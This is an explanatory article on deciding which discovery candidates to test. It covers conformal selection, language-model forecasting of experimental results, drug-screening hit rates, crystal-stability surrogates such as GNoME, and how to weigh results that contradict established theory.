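For example, take n = 999, m = 2,000 and q = 20%. If 4 failures in the calibration set score at least as high as the 50th new candidate, then p = 0.005. The estimated number of false selections is 10 out of 50, or 20%, which is just acceptable. If 7 failures score at least as high as the 60th candidate, the estimate is 16 out of 60, or 27%, so a list of 60 is too long.

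Jin and Candès prove that the expected share of false selections is at most q, however bad the model is. A bad model usually produces a short or empty list. The proof requires the calibration set and the new candidates to be exchangeable, which they are if both are random samples from the same pool.

The team tested the method on 41,127 compounds, about 3 percent of them active against HIV. They trained a small neural network on 60 percent of the compounds, calibrated on 20 percent and selected from the remaining 8,000 or so. The figures are averages over 100 random splits.

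| Limit q | Compounds selected | False selections | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 64.2 | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41.0% |

A strict limit keeps most inactive compounds off the list but also misses most of the active ones. Raising the limit, q, from 20 to 50 percent adds about 176 tests and finds 70 more active compounds, or one for every 2.5 extra tests. At $10,000 a test, the longer list is better if an active compound is worth more than about $25,000. A laboratory should therefore choose q based on its costs, and a limit of 10 percent, though respectable in a paper, may be far too strict.

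Ordinary calibrated predictions don't provide the same protection. Jin and Candès also used a standard method that gives each compound a set of possible outcomes, with a 90 percent chance that the set contains the right one. When they selected the compounds whose set contained only "active", about 80 percent of the selections were false. When they raised the chance to 99 percent, more than 35 percent were still false. Most compounds had received the set "active or inactive", which always contains the right outcome, so nearly all the errors were among the few compounds that the laboratory would want to test.

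The limit q also applies to an average over many repetitions, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses. A method whose list was perfect nine times out of ten and entirely wrong the tenth time would still meet a 10 percent limit. That may be acceptable for a company that screens every month, but not for a small team with money for only one batch.

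### When new candidates differ from past ones

Exchangeability is often unrealistic in discovery. Chemists choose which compounds to test and may prefer certain structures, so the tested compounds may not represent the untested ones. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) corrects for this by giving more weight to tested compounds that resemble the untested ones. The correction works if the chemists' choices depended only on recorded features, such as a molecule's structure, and if the researcher knows the right weights. It can't correct for a change in how structure relates to activity, for example when the target is a different protein.

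A change in the base rate is enough to break the original limit. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, considers past data in which 20 percent of candidates failed and a new pool in which 80 percent will. With a limit of 10 percent, the share of false selections can approach

0.8 × 0.10/0.20 = 40%

The reason is that F counts only failures, but step 3 divides by the whole calibration set. If failures were rarer in the past than they are now, F is too small and every new candidate looks safer than it is. The limit holds if failures were at least as common then as now and scored the same way.

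One remedy is to divide by the number of past failures plus 1 instead of n + 1. The base rate then no longer matters, but p can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of past failures. Step 4 therefore selects either no candidates or at least m/(q(K + 1)) of them. With 199 past failures, 2,000 new candidates and a 10 percent limit, that minimum is 100. If the pool contains only 20 true candidates, at least 80 percent of any such list is wrong, so the method can stay within the limit only by selecting nothing most of the time.

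Choi's other remedy is to run a pilot, testing a random sample of the new pool and calibrating on the results. This is sound even when the old data are misleading. But at $10,000 a test, a pilot of 100 costs $1 million and, with a base rate of 1 percent, finds about one true candidate. With a pilot that size, the shortlist would also have to include at least 199 of the 2,000 candidates. Pilots suit projects where tests are cheap or successes are fairly common.

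New failures may also differ from past ones. Choi shows that if even a small fraction of new failures score higher than past ones, false selections can approach 100 percent of the list in the worst case. This is a serious concern for generated candidates, because a program that searches for high scores will tend to find failures that the scoring model mistakenly rates highly, and a calibration set of ordinary compounds contains nothing like them.

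### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models can estimate success without a dataset of similar tests. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early benchmark of this ability. Each question pairs the abstract of a published neuroscience paper with a version that has a different result, such as "increases" in place of "decreases", and asks which is real. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that language models clearly beat 171 experts at this task. But choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting from a plan, because one of the abstracts already contains the correct result.

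*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by language models and 119 experts with the effects measured in a large behavioural study. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, similar to the experts' 0.87, while GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07.

Forecasts in the natural sciences proved harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, while others required a number or an explanation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got 14 to 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent.

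The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5 percent of the time when they rated an outcome as hard to predict without the experiment, and about 80 percent when they rated it as easy. The models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever their confidence. For screening, this difference matters more than average accuracy, because a laboratory could act on the experts' confident forecasts and test the rest, but it couldn't tell which of the models' forecasts to trust. Longer reasoning may not help, since *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) cites evidence that it doesn't reliably improve calibration and can make it worse.

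Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models under more realistic conditions. Each model worked as an agent for up to eight hours, with web search, software and a graphics processor. It had to rank a set of experiments by their measured result, such as the yield of a reaction with different additives. There were 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. The score is the rank correlation,

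1 - 6 Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

On the published tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, but completed only 44 of them because a biological-risk filter blocked most of the others. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. In a typical run, the agent put 64 percent of pairs in the right order. The published tasks were harder than average because the team avoided simple trends and chose many tasks partly for their difficulty. On the unpublished tasks, which nobody had selected by model score, the agents with at least nine results averaged 0.21 to 0.41.

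A score near 0.5 is modest but useful. Suppose predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and a laboratory wants to find the best tenth of its candidates. If it tests the tenth with the highest predictions, about 32 percent of them will belong to the best tenth, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. The laboratory would then need about three tests per success instead of ten. An average forecasting run cost between $0.22 and $65.91 depending on the model, and the typical task had 16 experiments, so even the most expensive model cost roughly $4 per candidate.

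Scores varied widely between measurements, which the averages don't show. Every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but between -0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand. A laboratory should therefore check a model on the kind of measurement the laboratory makes before using it as a screen.

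Running a model at a higher effort setting doesn't seem to improve its forecasts much. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest setting as at medium and was no more accurate. Asking several models for a consensus also looks unpromising, because their rankings agreed with one another (0.52) much more than with the measurements (0.33). Tu's team attributes this to shared assumptions, for instance that more of some property always gives a better result.

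Prediction has made clearer progress in machine-learning research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at choosing which of two research ideas would work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for the same task on results from public leaderboards. In *TasteVal*, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments and closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best possible accuracy. The models could see earlier results from the same project, which makes this easier than judging a new idea.

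### Hit rates in drug screening

Drug screening provides the most direct evidence, because laboratories have bought and tested thousands of compounds that programs selected. In the CACHE contests, research groups choose compounds for a protein and an independent laboratory tests them. In *CACHE Challenge #3*, Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that 23 groups chose 1,739 compounds for a coronavirus protein, and tests confirmed 28 of them, from nine groups. *Cache*, a paper by a team that used the Rosetta software in the first contest, reports that the median group found two hits in the first round. That team found one, then two more among related compounds in the second round, so three of its 138 compounds met the organisers' standard.

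Some recent results are much better. Deep Origin, a drug-discovery company, searched about 80 billion compounds and tested the ones it selected against several proteins, including IRAK4 and CD73.

| Test | Compounds tested | Active | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid receptor, no prediction | 284,220 | 51 | 0.018% |
| CACHE 3, all groups | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% |
| CD73, an earlier AI screen | 335 | 1 | 0.3% |
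| CD73, Deep Origin | 183 | 56 | 31% |
| IRAK4, Deep Origin | 127 | 19 | 15% |

LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* describes another recent system, BoltzMol-1, which found hits for 6 of 10 difficult proteins with only 28 to 51 compounds tested on each. A University of Strasbourg summary of a 2026 study reports that Boltz-2 had twice the success rate of any other method at rescoring ten lists of compounds with known test results.

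The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because some proteins are easier to bind than others and laboratories set different standards for a hit. The threshold in the first CACHE contest was fairly weak binding, at concentrations up to 150 micromolar. The two CD73 screens are better evidence of progress because they tested the same protein, although the single hit in the earlier screen was so weak that a 100-micromolar limit would have excluded it.

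A high hit rate may also mean that a program selects molecules similar to those chemists already know. The goal of the third CACHE contest was to find new kinds of molecule, and more than 85 percent of the compounds were chemically new. Yet 27 of the 28 hits contained a group that imitates adenine, part of the protein's natural partner, as did the strongest binders already known. Either the catalogue held no good alternatives or the programs couldn't find them. If a laboratory optimizes its screen only for hits, it will push the screen towards familiar molecules.

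The tests can also miss true candidates, which the cost formula does not account for. Herasymenko's team soaked crystals of the protein in every compound and saw 44 of the compounds bind. The earlier binding tests had detected only 22 of these, and a retest identified three more as hits. The others may bind too weakly to be useful.

Small tests make it hard to tell good screens from bad ones. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, one team's docking had a hit rate of about 3.4 percent, while none of the 24 compounds from its other method worked. If the two methods were equally good, a test of 24 compounds would still produce no hits about 45 percent of the time. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports tests of 1,521 docked molecules against a bacterial enzyme. When the team drew smaller samples from these results, the hit rate stabilized only once the samples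 included several hundred molecules.

With that many tests, a laboratory can convert scores into the probabilities that the decision rule requires. The hit rate in the enzyme study rose steadily with the docking score, and *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* found the same for a different protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* sorts tested molecules by score and calculates the hit rate in a moving window of 50 or 100 molecules. If 10 molecules in a window of 100 are hits, the estimated hit rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.5 to 17 percent. The low end of that interval is just above 5 percent, so a laboratory with a 5 percent threshold can justify testing the next molecule with a similar score.

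## Surrogate models as cheap first tests

For crystals, the usual first screen is a surrogate model trained on past DFT calculations. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) reports that DFT takes up to 45 percent of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. A surrogate estimates the energies that DFT would calculate, but orders of magnitude faster, so a laboratory can run it on millions of candidates and save DFT for the best ones.

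### How a surrogate ranks crystals

A DFT calculation on a new crystal starts from a rough guess of the atoms' positions. The program computes the energy and the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little, and repeats until the forces are close to zero, a process chemists call relaxation. Each step produces a snapshot of positions, energies and forces that makes good training data. One widely used set contains 1.58 million snapshots from 146,000 crystals in the Materials Project.

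The most successful surrogates are universal interatomic potentials, neural networks that learn from such snapshots to predict energies and forces for most chemical elements. A potential can relax a new crystal without DFT and predict its final energy. A program then compares this energy with those of competing compounds, ranks the candidates by the difference, and sends the top candidates to DFT.

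### Energy above the convex hull

The comparison matters because a crystal can have a low energy and still decompose into something with a lower energy. Chemists start from the formation energy, which is the energy of a compound minus that of its pure elements. They usually give it per atom, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of -400 meV per atom. A program proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A, at 0, and one unit of AB, for an average of

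(2 × 0 + 2 × (-400)) / 4 = -200 meV per atom

If A₃B has a formation energy of -150 meV, it lies 50 meV above this mixture and tends to decompose, even though it is more stable than the pure elements. At -230 meV, it would lie 30 meV below the mixture and count as stable.

On a graph of formation energy against composition, the lowest possible mixtures form a chain of straight lines called the convex hull. A crystal's energy above the hull is its vertical distance from these lines. The hull moves when someone finds a new compound. If the new compound is A₂B and has a formation energy of -360 meV, the best mixture for A₃B becomes one atom of A and one unit of A₂B, at -270. The version of A₃B at -230 is now 40 meV above the hull and no longer counts as stable.

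These hulls usually have no temperature axis because DFT predictions are for zero temperature (Materials Project, *Glossary of Terms*). A crystal somewhat above the hull may also last a very long time, as diamond does.

### Matbench Discovery

Riebesell's team built the Matbench Discovery benchmark to test surrogates the way a laboratory would use them. The original training data consisted of about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project. The test crystals came from another group, which had replaced elements in Materials Project crystals with chemically similar ones and run DFT calculations on the resulting crystals. After removing duplicates, Riebesell's team had 215,488 test crystals, of which 32,942 (15.3 percent) were on or below the Materials Project's hull.

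A surrogate receives only the unrelaxed structure, because obtaining the relaxed one would require the DFT calculation that the surrogate is meant to avoid.

The main score is F1, which combines the hit rate with the recall, the share of stable crystals that the surrogate finds:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × recall / (hit rate + recall)

The benchmark also reports an acceleration factor, the hit rate divided by the base rate. With a base rate of 15.3 percent, the factor can't exceed about 6.5.

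In the December 2024 version, universal potentials had F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.82, and the other kinds of model scored 0.33 to 0.57. For the 10,000 crystals that each model ranked as most stable, the acceleration was as high as sixfold. The Matbench Discovery leaderboard of November 2026 includes these models:

| Model | Added | Average error (meV per atom) | Hit rate | F1 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
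| M3GNet | 2022 | 75 | 44% | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 2023 | 57 | 58% | 0.67 | 3.8 |
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 2024 | 36 | 77% | 0.82 | 5.0 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 2025 | 18 | 93% | 0.93 | 6.1 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, ranked first | 2026 | 17 | 93% | 0.94 | 6.1 |

Some of this progress comes from more training data. The last two models were trained on much larger datasets, whereas the best listed model trained only on the original data scores 0.86. Most of the test crystals are also no longer structurally new to the latest models. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *CrystalJev* that 99.4 percent of them have a structural counterpart in Alexandria, a database that supplied training data for the newest potentials.

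The test pool also has a high share of stable crystals, which raises the hit rate. Judging from its scores, the top model passes about 94 percent of the stable crystals and 1.3 percent of the unstable ones. If only 1 percent of the pool were stable, the same error rates would mean that about 43 percent of the crystals it passed were stable, instead of 93 percent.

### Why a low average error is not enough

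A surrogate's errors matter most for crystals close to the hull. An error of 20 meV is enough to make it wrongly accept a crystal that lies 10 meV above the hull, but it can be off by 50 meV for a crystal 200 meV above and still correctly reject it. The average error over all crystals doesn't show how large the errors are near the hull.

In the early results, a model called CGCNN had an average error of 138 meV per atom, worse than the 124 from always guessing the average, yet it found stable crystals 2.9 times as often as chance. A modified version, CGCNN+P, reduced the error to 113 meV, but its hit rate was 39 percent, down from CGCNN's 44. Riebesell and colleagues found that CGCNN+P's predictions clustered more closely around the hull, where small errors change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

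Errors near the hull also produce more false positives than false negatives, because more crystals lie just above it than just below. In the benchmark, 1.6 times as many lie in the 25 meV above the hull as in the 25 meV below it. Kang and colleagues describe this with a density of crystals proportional to e^(κE), where E is the true distance above the hull. If a surrogate's errors are unbiased and normally distributed with standard deviation s, a crystal that it places exactly on the hull is stable with probability

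Φ(-κs)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of 1.6 gives κ = ln(1.6)/25, or about 0.019 per meV. With s = 30 meV, the probability is only 29 percent. Halving the errors raises it to 39 percent, and even a very accurate surrogate would only approach 50. In the real data, 19 to 46 percent of the crystals that potentials trained on Materials Project data placed within 5 meV of the hull were stable.

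Riebesell's team suggests that surrogates predict energies that are too low because their training data, from the Materials Project, contain an unusually high share of stable crystals. If so, adding high-energy structures should reduce the bias. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) reports that two sets of DFT calculations disagree by 6 to 8 meV per atom, so even with better training data, no surrogate can reliably resolve smaller differences in stability.

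A laboratory can also choose a cut-off other than the hull. Kang's team showed that for potentials trained on Materials Project data, a cut-off at zero is the best choice only if a failed attempt costs 18 to 48 percent of what a success is worth. If each attempt is an expensive synthesis, the cut-off should be stricter. About 200 DFT results on randomly chosen candidates are enough to convert predicted distances into probabilities, which the laboratory can then use in the decision rule p > C/V.

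### GNoME's loop

The best-known use of a surrogate for crystals is GNoME, from Google DeepMind. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. **Proposal.** A program replaces some or all of the atoms of an element in a known crystal. Over the whole project this produced more than a billion candidates.
2. **Prediction.** Ten networks estimate each candidate's energy, and the program uses the median. Each network tries 20 volumes, from 80 to 120 percent of the original, because the candidate has not been relaxed. Candidates predicted to lie up to 50 meV above the hull still pass, so that fewer stable ones are lost.
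3. **DFT check.** For each chemical formula, DFT tests the structure with the lowest predicted energy.
4. **Retraining.** The DFT results join the training data, and the stable crystals join the pool that the program alters in the next round.

A parallel loop started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random structures for each promising formula. Over six rounds, the hit rate rose steadily from under 6 percent to over 80 percent for candidates with a structure, and from under 3 percent to 33 percent for candidates with only a formula. The average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom.

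The project found 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull, but only 381,000 were on the hull once the new structures were included. The hit rates are measured against the Materials Project, so a crystal can count as a hit even if another GNoME crystal is more stable. Kang and colleagues measured how much the choice of hull can matter. They used a potential called ORB-v3 to pick 100 new crystals. DFT calculations showed that 98 were stable against the Materials Project's hull, but only 52 were stable against a hull that also included Alexandria's crystals.

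Merchant's team checked the results with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84 percent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the loop can find real crystals, but it gives little indication of how many of the others are real, since nobody has tried to make most of them.

### Stable on a computer

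In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) argue that a new material should be credible, novel and useful, and that there is scant evidence that GNoME's crystals are all three. They looked at 250 entries from a small public selection and 10 random entries from the full list of 384,870. They found that each of the 10 random entries had the same basic structure as a known crystal.

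About 42,000 entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, technetium or plutonium, which makes most of them impractical. A more serious problem, which also arose in the A-Lab dispute, is that many others depend on an orderly arrangement of nearly identical metals. In TbSmSeO₂, for instance, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, but they have the same charge and almost the same size, so they would almost certainly mix in a furnace.

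The hull misses this because it is based on zero-temperature calculations, which leave out the entropy of random mixing. Randomly mixing two metals in equal amounts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin that is about 60 meV. Two of the compound's five atoms are these metals, so mixing lowers its free energy by roughly 24 meV per atom, more than the average error of the best surrogates. A more accurate surrogate would still leave this out, because surrogates are trained to reproduce the zero-temperature calculations.

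Cheetham and Seshadri also object to the word "material", which they reserve for compounds that do something useful. In their view, GNoME produced a list of proposed compounds. In their announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) fairly called the crystals promising candidates for synthesis. But they also said the crystals multiplied the number of "technologically viable materials", which computed stability can't establish.

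The critics accept that the predicted compositions are generally credible and that the approach is sound. They suggest treating nearly identical metals as interchangeable and then comparing each prediction with known structures, much like the novelty check for MatterGen's crystals. A program could do this before DFT with little computation.

### Two screens in a row

A laboratory can put a second, more accurate screen between a surrogate and the final test. In the earlier example, with a base rate of 1 percent, a $10 screen reduced the cost per discovery from $1,000,000 to $73,125. The laboratory could then run a $100 screen on the candidates that pass. This second screen would pass 90 percent of the true ones and, if its errors are independent of the first screen's, 10 percent of the wrong ones.

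Of 10,000 candidates, 80 true and 495 wrong ones pass the $10 screen. The $100 screen then passes 72 of the true ones and about 50 of the wrong ones. If both screens make the same mistakes, all 495 wrong ones pass both.

| Cost per discovery | $10 screen only | Both, independent errors | Both, same false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $1,250 | $2,188 | $2,188 |
| Verifying the true candidate | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
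| Verifying false positives | $61,875 | $6,875 | $68,750 |
| Total | $73,125 | $19,063 | $80,938 |
| Hit rate | 13.9% | 59.3% | 12.7% |

If the two screens share errors, the second does harm, because it costs money and rejects a tenth of the true candidates without removing any wrong ones. A partly independent second screen is still worth its cost here if it rejects more than about 11 percent of the wrong candidates that reach it. If half of those wrong candidates were certain to pass and the rest had the usual 10 percent chance, the cost per discovery would be $50,000.

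Two surrogates trained on the same data are likely to share errors. The top 15 models on the November 2026 leaderboard all trained on the same three datasets, although two added a fourth. In the earlier version, all the potentials were wrong at once on only 4 percent of examples, so different designs provide some independence. A different kind of check, such as a test for likely disorder, should provide more. Whatever the second screen is, the laboratory should measure its error rate on candidates that have already passed the first, because an error rate from a general benchmark would be too optimistic.

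Choosing which candidates get the extra calculation also helps. Suppose a success is worth $20,000, an attempt costs $10,000 and a DFT calculation that settles the question costs $1,000. For a candidate with probability p of being stable, an immediate attempt is worth $20,000p - $10,000 on average, and running DFT before deciding is worth $10,000p - $1,000. DFT is the best choice only when p is between 10 and 90 percent. Below 10 percent, the candidate isn't worth the calculation, and above 90 percent, an immediate attempt is worth more on average.

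Kang and colleagues tested this idea on an intermediate step, relaxing a crystal with a potential. This takes about 30 times as much computation as evaluating the crystal once. When they could relax only a tenth of the candidates, relaxing the ones closest to the decision threshold gave 76 to 78 percent of the benefit of relaxing them all. Relaxing the most promising ones gave at most 4 percent, because a laboratory would have tried those anyway.

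### Searches that exploit the surrogate's errors

Ranking a fixed list by surrogate score favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. An optimiser makes this worse because it can keep changing a design until it reaches a region where the surrogate is badly wrong.

Suppose that adding x percent of some element to an alloy increases its strength by 8x - x² units, and that all past tests used between 0 and 2 percent. The best straight line through those data is 6x + 0.67, which is never off by more than 0.67 within that range. An optimiser that can go up to 10 percent will choose 10, where the line predicts a gain of about 61 units but the alloy actually loses 20.

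One remedy is to keep the search near the data. If the optimiser may go only 1 percentage point beyond the tested range, it chooses 3 percent. The line predicts a gain of 18.7 there, and the true gain is 15, which is still better than the 12 at the edge of the old data. The laboratory can then test that alloy, retrain the surrogate and extend the range again. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) keeps its search near the data by measuring how far each wing design is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and excluding designs beyond a set distance. The paper also describes conservative models, which are penalised during training for optimistic predictions about unfamiliar designs.

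*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and the best designs as the main source of error. It also proves better guarantees for surrogates trained to rank designs than for those trained to predict exact values. That makes sense because the optimiser needs only the ranking, but a surrogate that ranks past designs correctly may still misrank designs very different from them.

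DFT checks remove errors that only the surrogate makes, but a search can also exploit errors in DFT itself. One GNoME entry, TbSmF₃₀, has far more fluorine than the usual valence rules allow, much of it as separate F₂ molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest that such entries may come from the difficulty of calculating the energy of a gas. Catching DFT's errors requires a different method of calculation or a chemist's judgment.

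### Unfamiliar candidates

A surrogate can also fail without any optimiser, because new candidates differ from old ones. Kang and colleagues generated 8,000 new crystals and recorded the predictions of eight surrogates before running DFT on random samples. Of the 1,984 crystals with DFT results, 113 (5.7 percent) were stable. All eight surrogates overestimated this share, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, so they predicted up to 39 percent too many stable crystals.

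The surrogates still scored a randomly chosen stable crystal above a randomly chosen unstable one 93 to 97 percent of the time. Because they rank crystals well, the error matters mainly for budgeting.

To fix this, the team tested a random sample of the new pool. After they recalibrated the surrogates on 595 of the new results, the forecasts for the next sample were within 0.9 points of the truth, with no clear bias. Methods that tried to correct the forecasts without new results did worse. But recalibrating on a very small sample can make forecasts worse. With only 25 results, a simple recalibration did so more often than not, and a cautious version that stayed closer to the original forecast did so in 20 to 42 percent of trials.

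A pilot of this size is realistic when each test is a DFT calculation, but it corrects only the surrogate's errors relative to DFT, not the errors in DFT itself. *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), warns that learned models can amplify a simulation's errors in unfamiliar conditions. Only measurements on real samples can reveal the simulation's errors.

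### False positives in the training data

GNoME's loop improves because each round adds new data, but a loop can also learn from its own mistakes. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidates, check them, keep the ones that pass and retrain on them. Let M be the share of generated candidates that are true and new, and U the share that are wrong. If the check passes a share s of the true ones and f of the wrong ones, then the wrong share of the newly accepted candidates is roughly

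fU / (sM + fU)

Suppose s = 90%, f = 1% and U = 80%. While discoveries are easy and M is 10%, about 8% of the new entries are wrong. When the easy discoveries run out and M falls to 0.1%, about 90% are wrong, even though the check is just as accurate. To keep the wrong share at 10% throughout, the laboratory would have to reduce f from about 1.3% in the early stage to about 0.013% in the late stage.

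Retraining can then amplify the errors. Suppose each round multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the system generates an accepted candidate rather than a true one it hasn't found yet. After 20 rounds, those odds have grown by a factor of more than 3,000. The system keeps producing variations on its early results, right or wrong, and may never reach the true candidate.

Avestimehr and colleagues propose anchoring, pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution at every round, for example by mixing in the original data. They prove that any candidate's probability then stays within a fixed factor of its starting value. Anchoring keeps the search broad but doesn't remove false entries, so the check must also get stricter as discoveries become rarer.

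GNoME is partly protected because its networks train on DFT results instead of their own predictions. When DFT shows that a promising crystal is unstable, that result corrects the next version. But a crystal that DFT wrongly accepts, such as an ordered version of a disordered compound, can become the starting point for more proposals. About 61 percent of the 381,000 stable crystals came from partial substitutions, which replace only some of an element's atoms and so can create this kind of order. The loop may therefore have multiplied errors that DFT could not detect. Occasional laboratory tests, or a disorder check before a crystal enters the pool, would limit these errors.

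### Choosing the next experiment

When several models fit the existing data, researchers often run the next experiment where the models' predictions differ most. This is efficient if one of the models is right, but if all of them lack the same feature, their predictions may agree where an experiment is most needed.

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on this problem. Each had to find a formula with three inputs. The true curve fell smoothly along one input, except for a narrow peak covering 7 percent of that input's range, and the starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposed formulas and chose two new measurements. The table shows the results of 32 trials for each method, except for the random-measurement figure, which is calculated.

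| Method | Trials with a measurement in the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 | Proposes no formulas |
| Random measurements | 82% expected | Proposes no formulas |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |

The complexity penalty contributed to the failure. Until a measurement falls in the peak, a formula with a peak fits no better than a smooth curve and has more constants, so it ranks lower. The leading smooth curves differed mainly at one end of the range, and GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring there. Before it reached the peak region, its top three formulas typically differed by less than the measurement noise, so most of these experiments could not have distinguished between them.

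Cang recommends spreading the early measurements across the widest gaps, then concentrating on anything unexpected. Following up on an unexpected result matters as much as finding it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the peak region in 32 of 64 trials. It solved all 10 trials in which it measured at three or more positions there, but only 1 of the other 22.

The test favoured gap-filling because that method's setup specified which input had the peak. If a feature occupied 7 percent of the range in each of three inputs, a random measurement would hit it about once in 2,900 attempts, and no laboratory could fill every gap. A laboratory would need background knowledge to choose which gaps to explore, and could reserve part of each batch for them even when all its current models make the same predictions.

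## When the theory is wrong or incomplete

These checks all assume that the background knowledge is correct. If it isn't, they can reject a true candidate, and researchers may never find out. Loosening the checks is also risky, because most results that contradict a well-tested theory turn out to be mistakes.

| | Quasicrystals | Faster-than-light neutrinos |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Sharp diffraction spots with tenfold symmetry from an aluminium-manganese alloy (1982) | Neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds too early after a 730-kilometre trip (2011) |
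| Theory it contradicted | Every ordered solid repeats at regular intervals | Nothing travels faster than light |
| Critics' suspicion | Several ordinary crystals had grown together | A fault in the timing |
| Later tests | Other laboratories found the same symmetry in many alloys, including large, nearly perfect grains | The team found a loose fibre-optic cable, and new measurements agreed with the speed of light |
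| Verdict | Real | Measurement error |

A filter that rejects every contradiction would have thrown out both results. One that accepts any clear measurement would have let both through.

The objection to quasicrystals rested on a proof. If a pattern repeats at regular intervals, a rotation by an angle θ that leaves it unchanged must turn each basic step of the pattern into a whole-number combination of basic steps. It follows that 2 cos θ must be a whole number, which allows rotations by a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn. A tenth of a turn gives 2 cos 36° ≈ 1.618, so no repeating pattern can have tenfold symmetry.

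The proof is correct, but the axiom that only a repeating structure can produce sharp spots is false. A theorem prover that used this axiom would have rejected the discovery with a valid proof. Dan Shechtman, who first saw the pattern, took two years to publish it, and the chemist Linus Pauling never accepted it.

Even at the time, the 2011 neutrino result was hard to reconcile with an earlier measurement as well as with a theory, whereas the quasicrystal contradicted only a generalisation from crystals already examined. Neutrinos from a supernova that astronomers saw in 1987 had travelled for about 168,000 years and arrived within hours of the light. At the speed measured in 2011, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison wasn't conclusive, because the supernova neutrinos had far less energy than the 2011 ones.

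### Contradiction as low odds

Instead of rejecting a candidate that contradicts a theory, a laboratory can give it low odds of being true. Bayes's rule then determines how evidence changes them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the candidate is true, divided by its probability if the candidate is false. If the odds that a candidate is true start at 1 to 1,000 and the likelihood ratio is 10,000, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91 percent. Vetoing a candidate is equivalent to setting its starting odds at zero, which no evidence can raise.

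The evidence can also come in stages. A first test with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. That exceeds the 5 percent threshold in the earlier example of a $10,000 test for a discovery worth $200,000, so the expensive test is now worth running. A second test with a ratio of 100 raises the odds to 10 to 1, if it doesn't share the first test's errors.

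Equipment faults limit how strong the evidence from a single experiment can be. The neutrino result was about six times its estimated uncertainty, which random error alone would produce roughly once in a billion tries. But if an undetected fault had a 1 percent chance of producing the same result, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however many neutrinos the team records. Starting odds of 1 to a million that the effect is real would then rise to at most 1 to 10,000. At that point, independent measurements are much more useful than extra data from the same detector.

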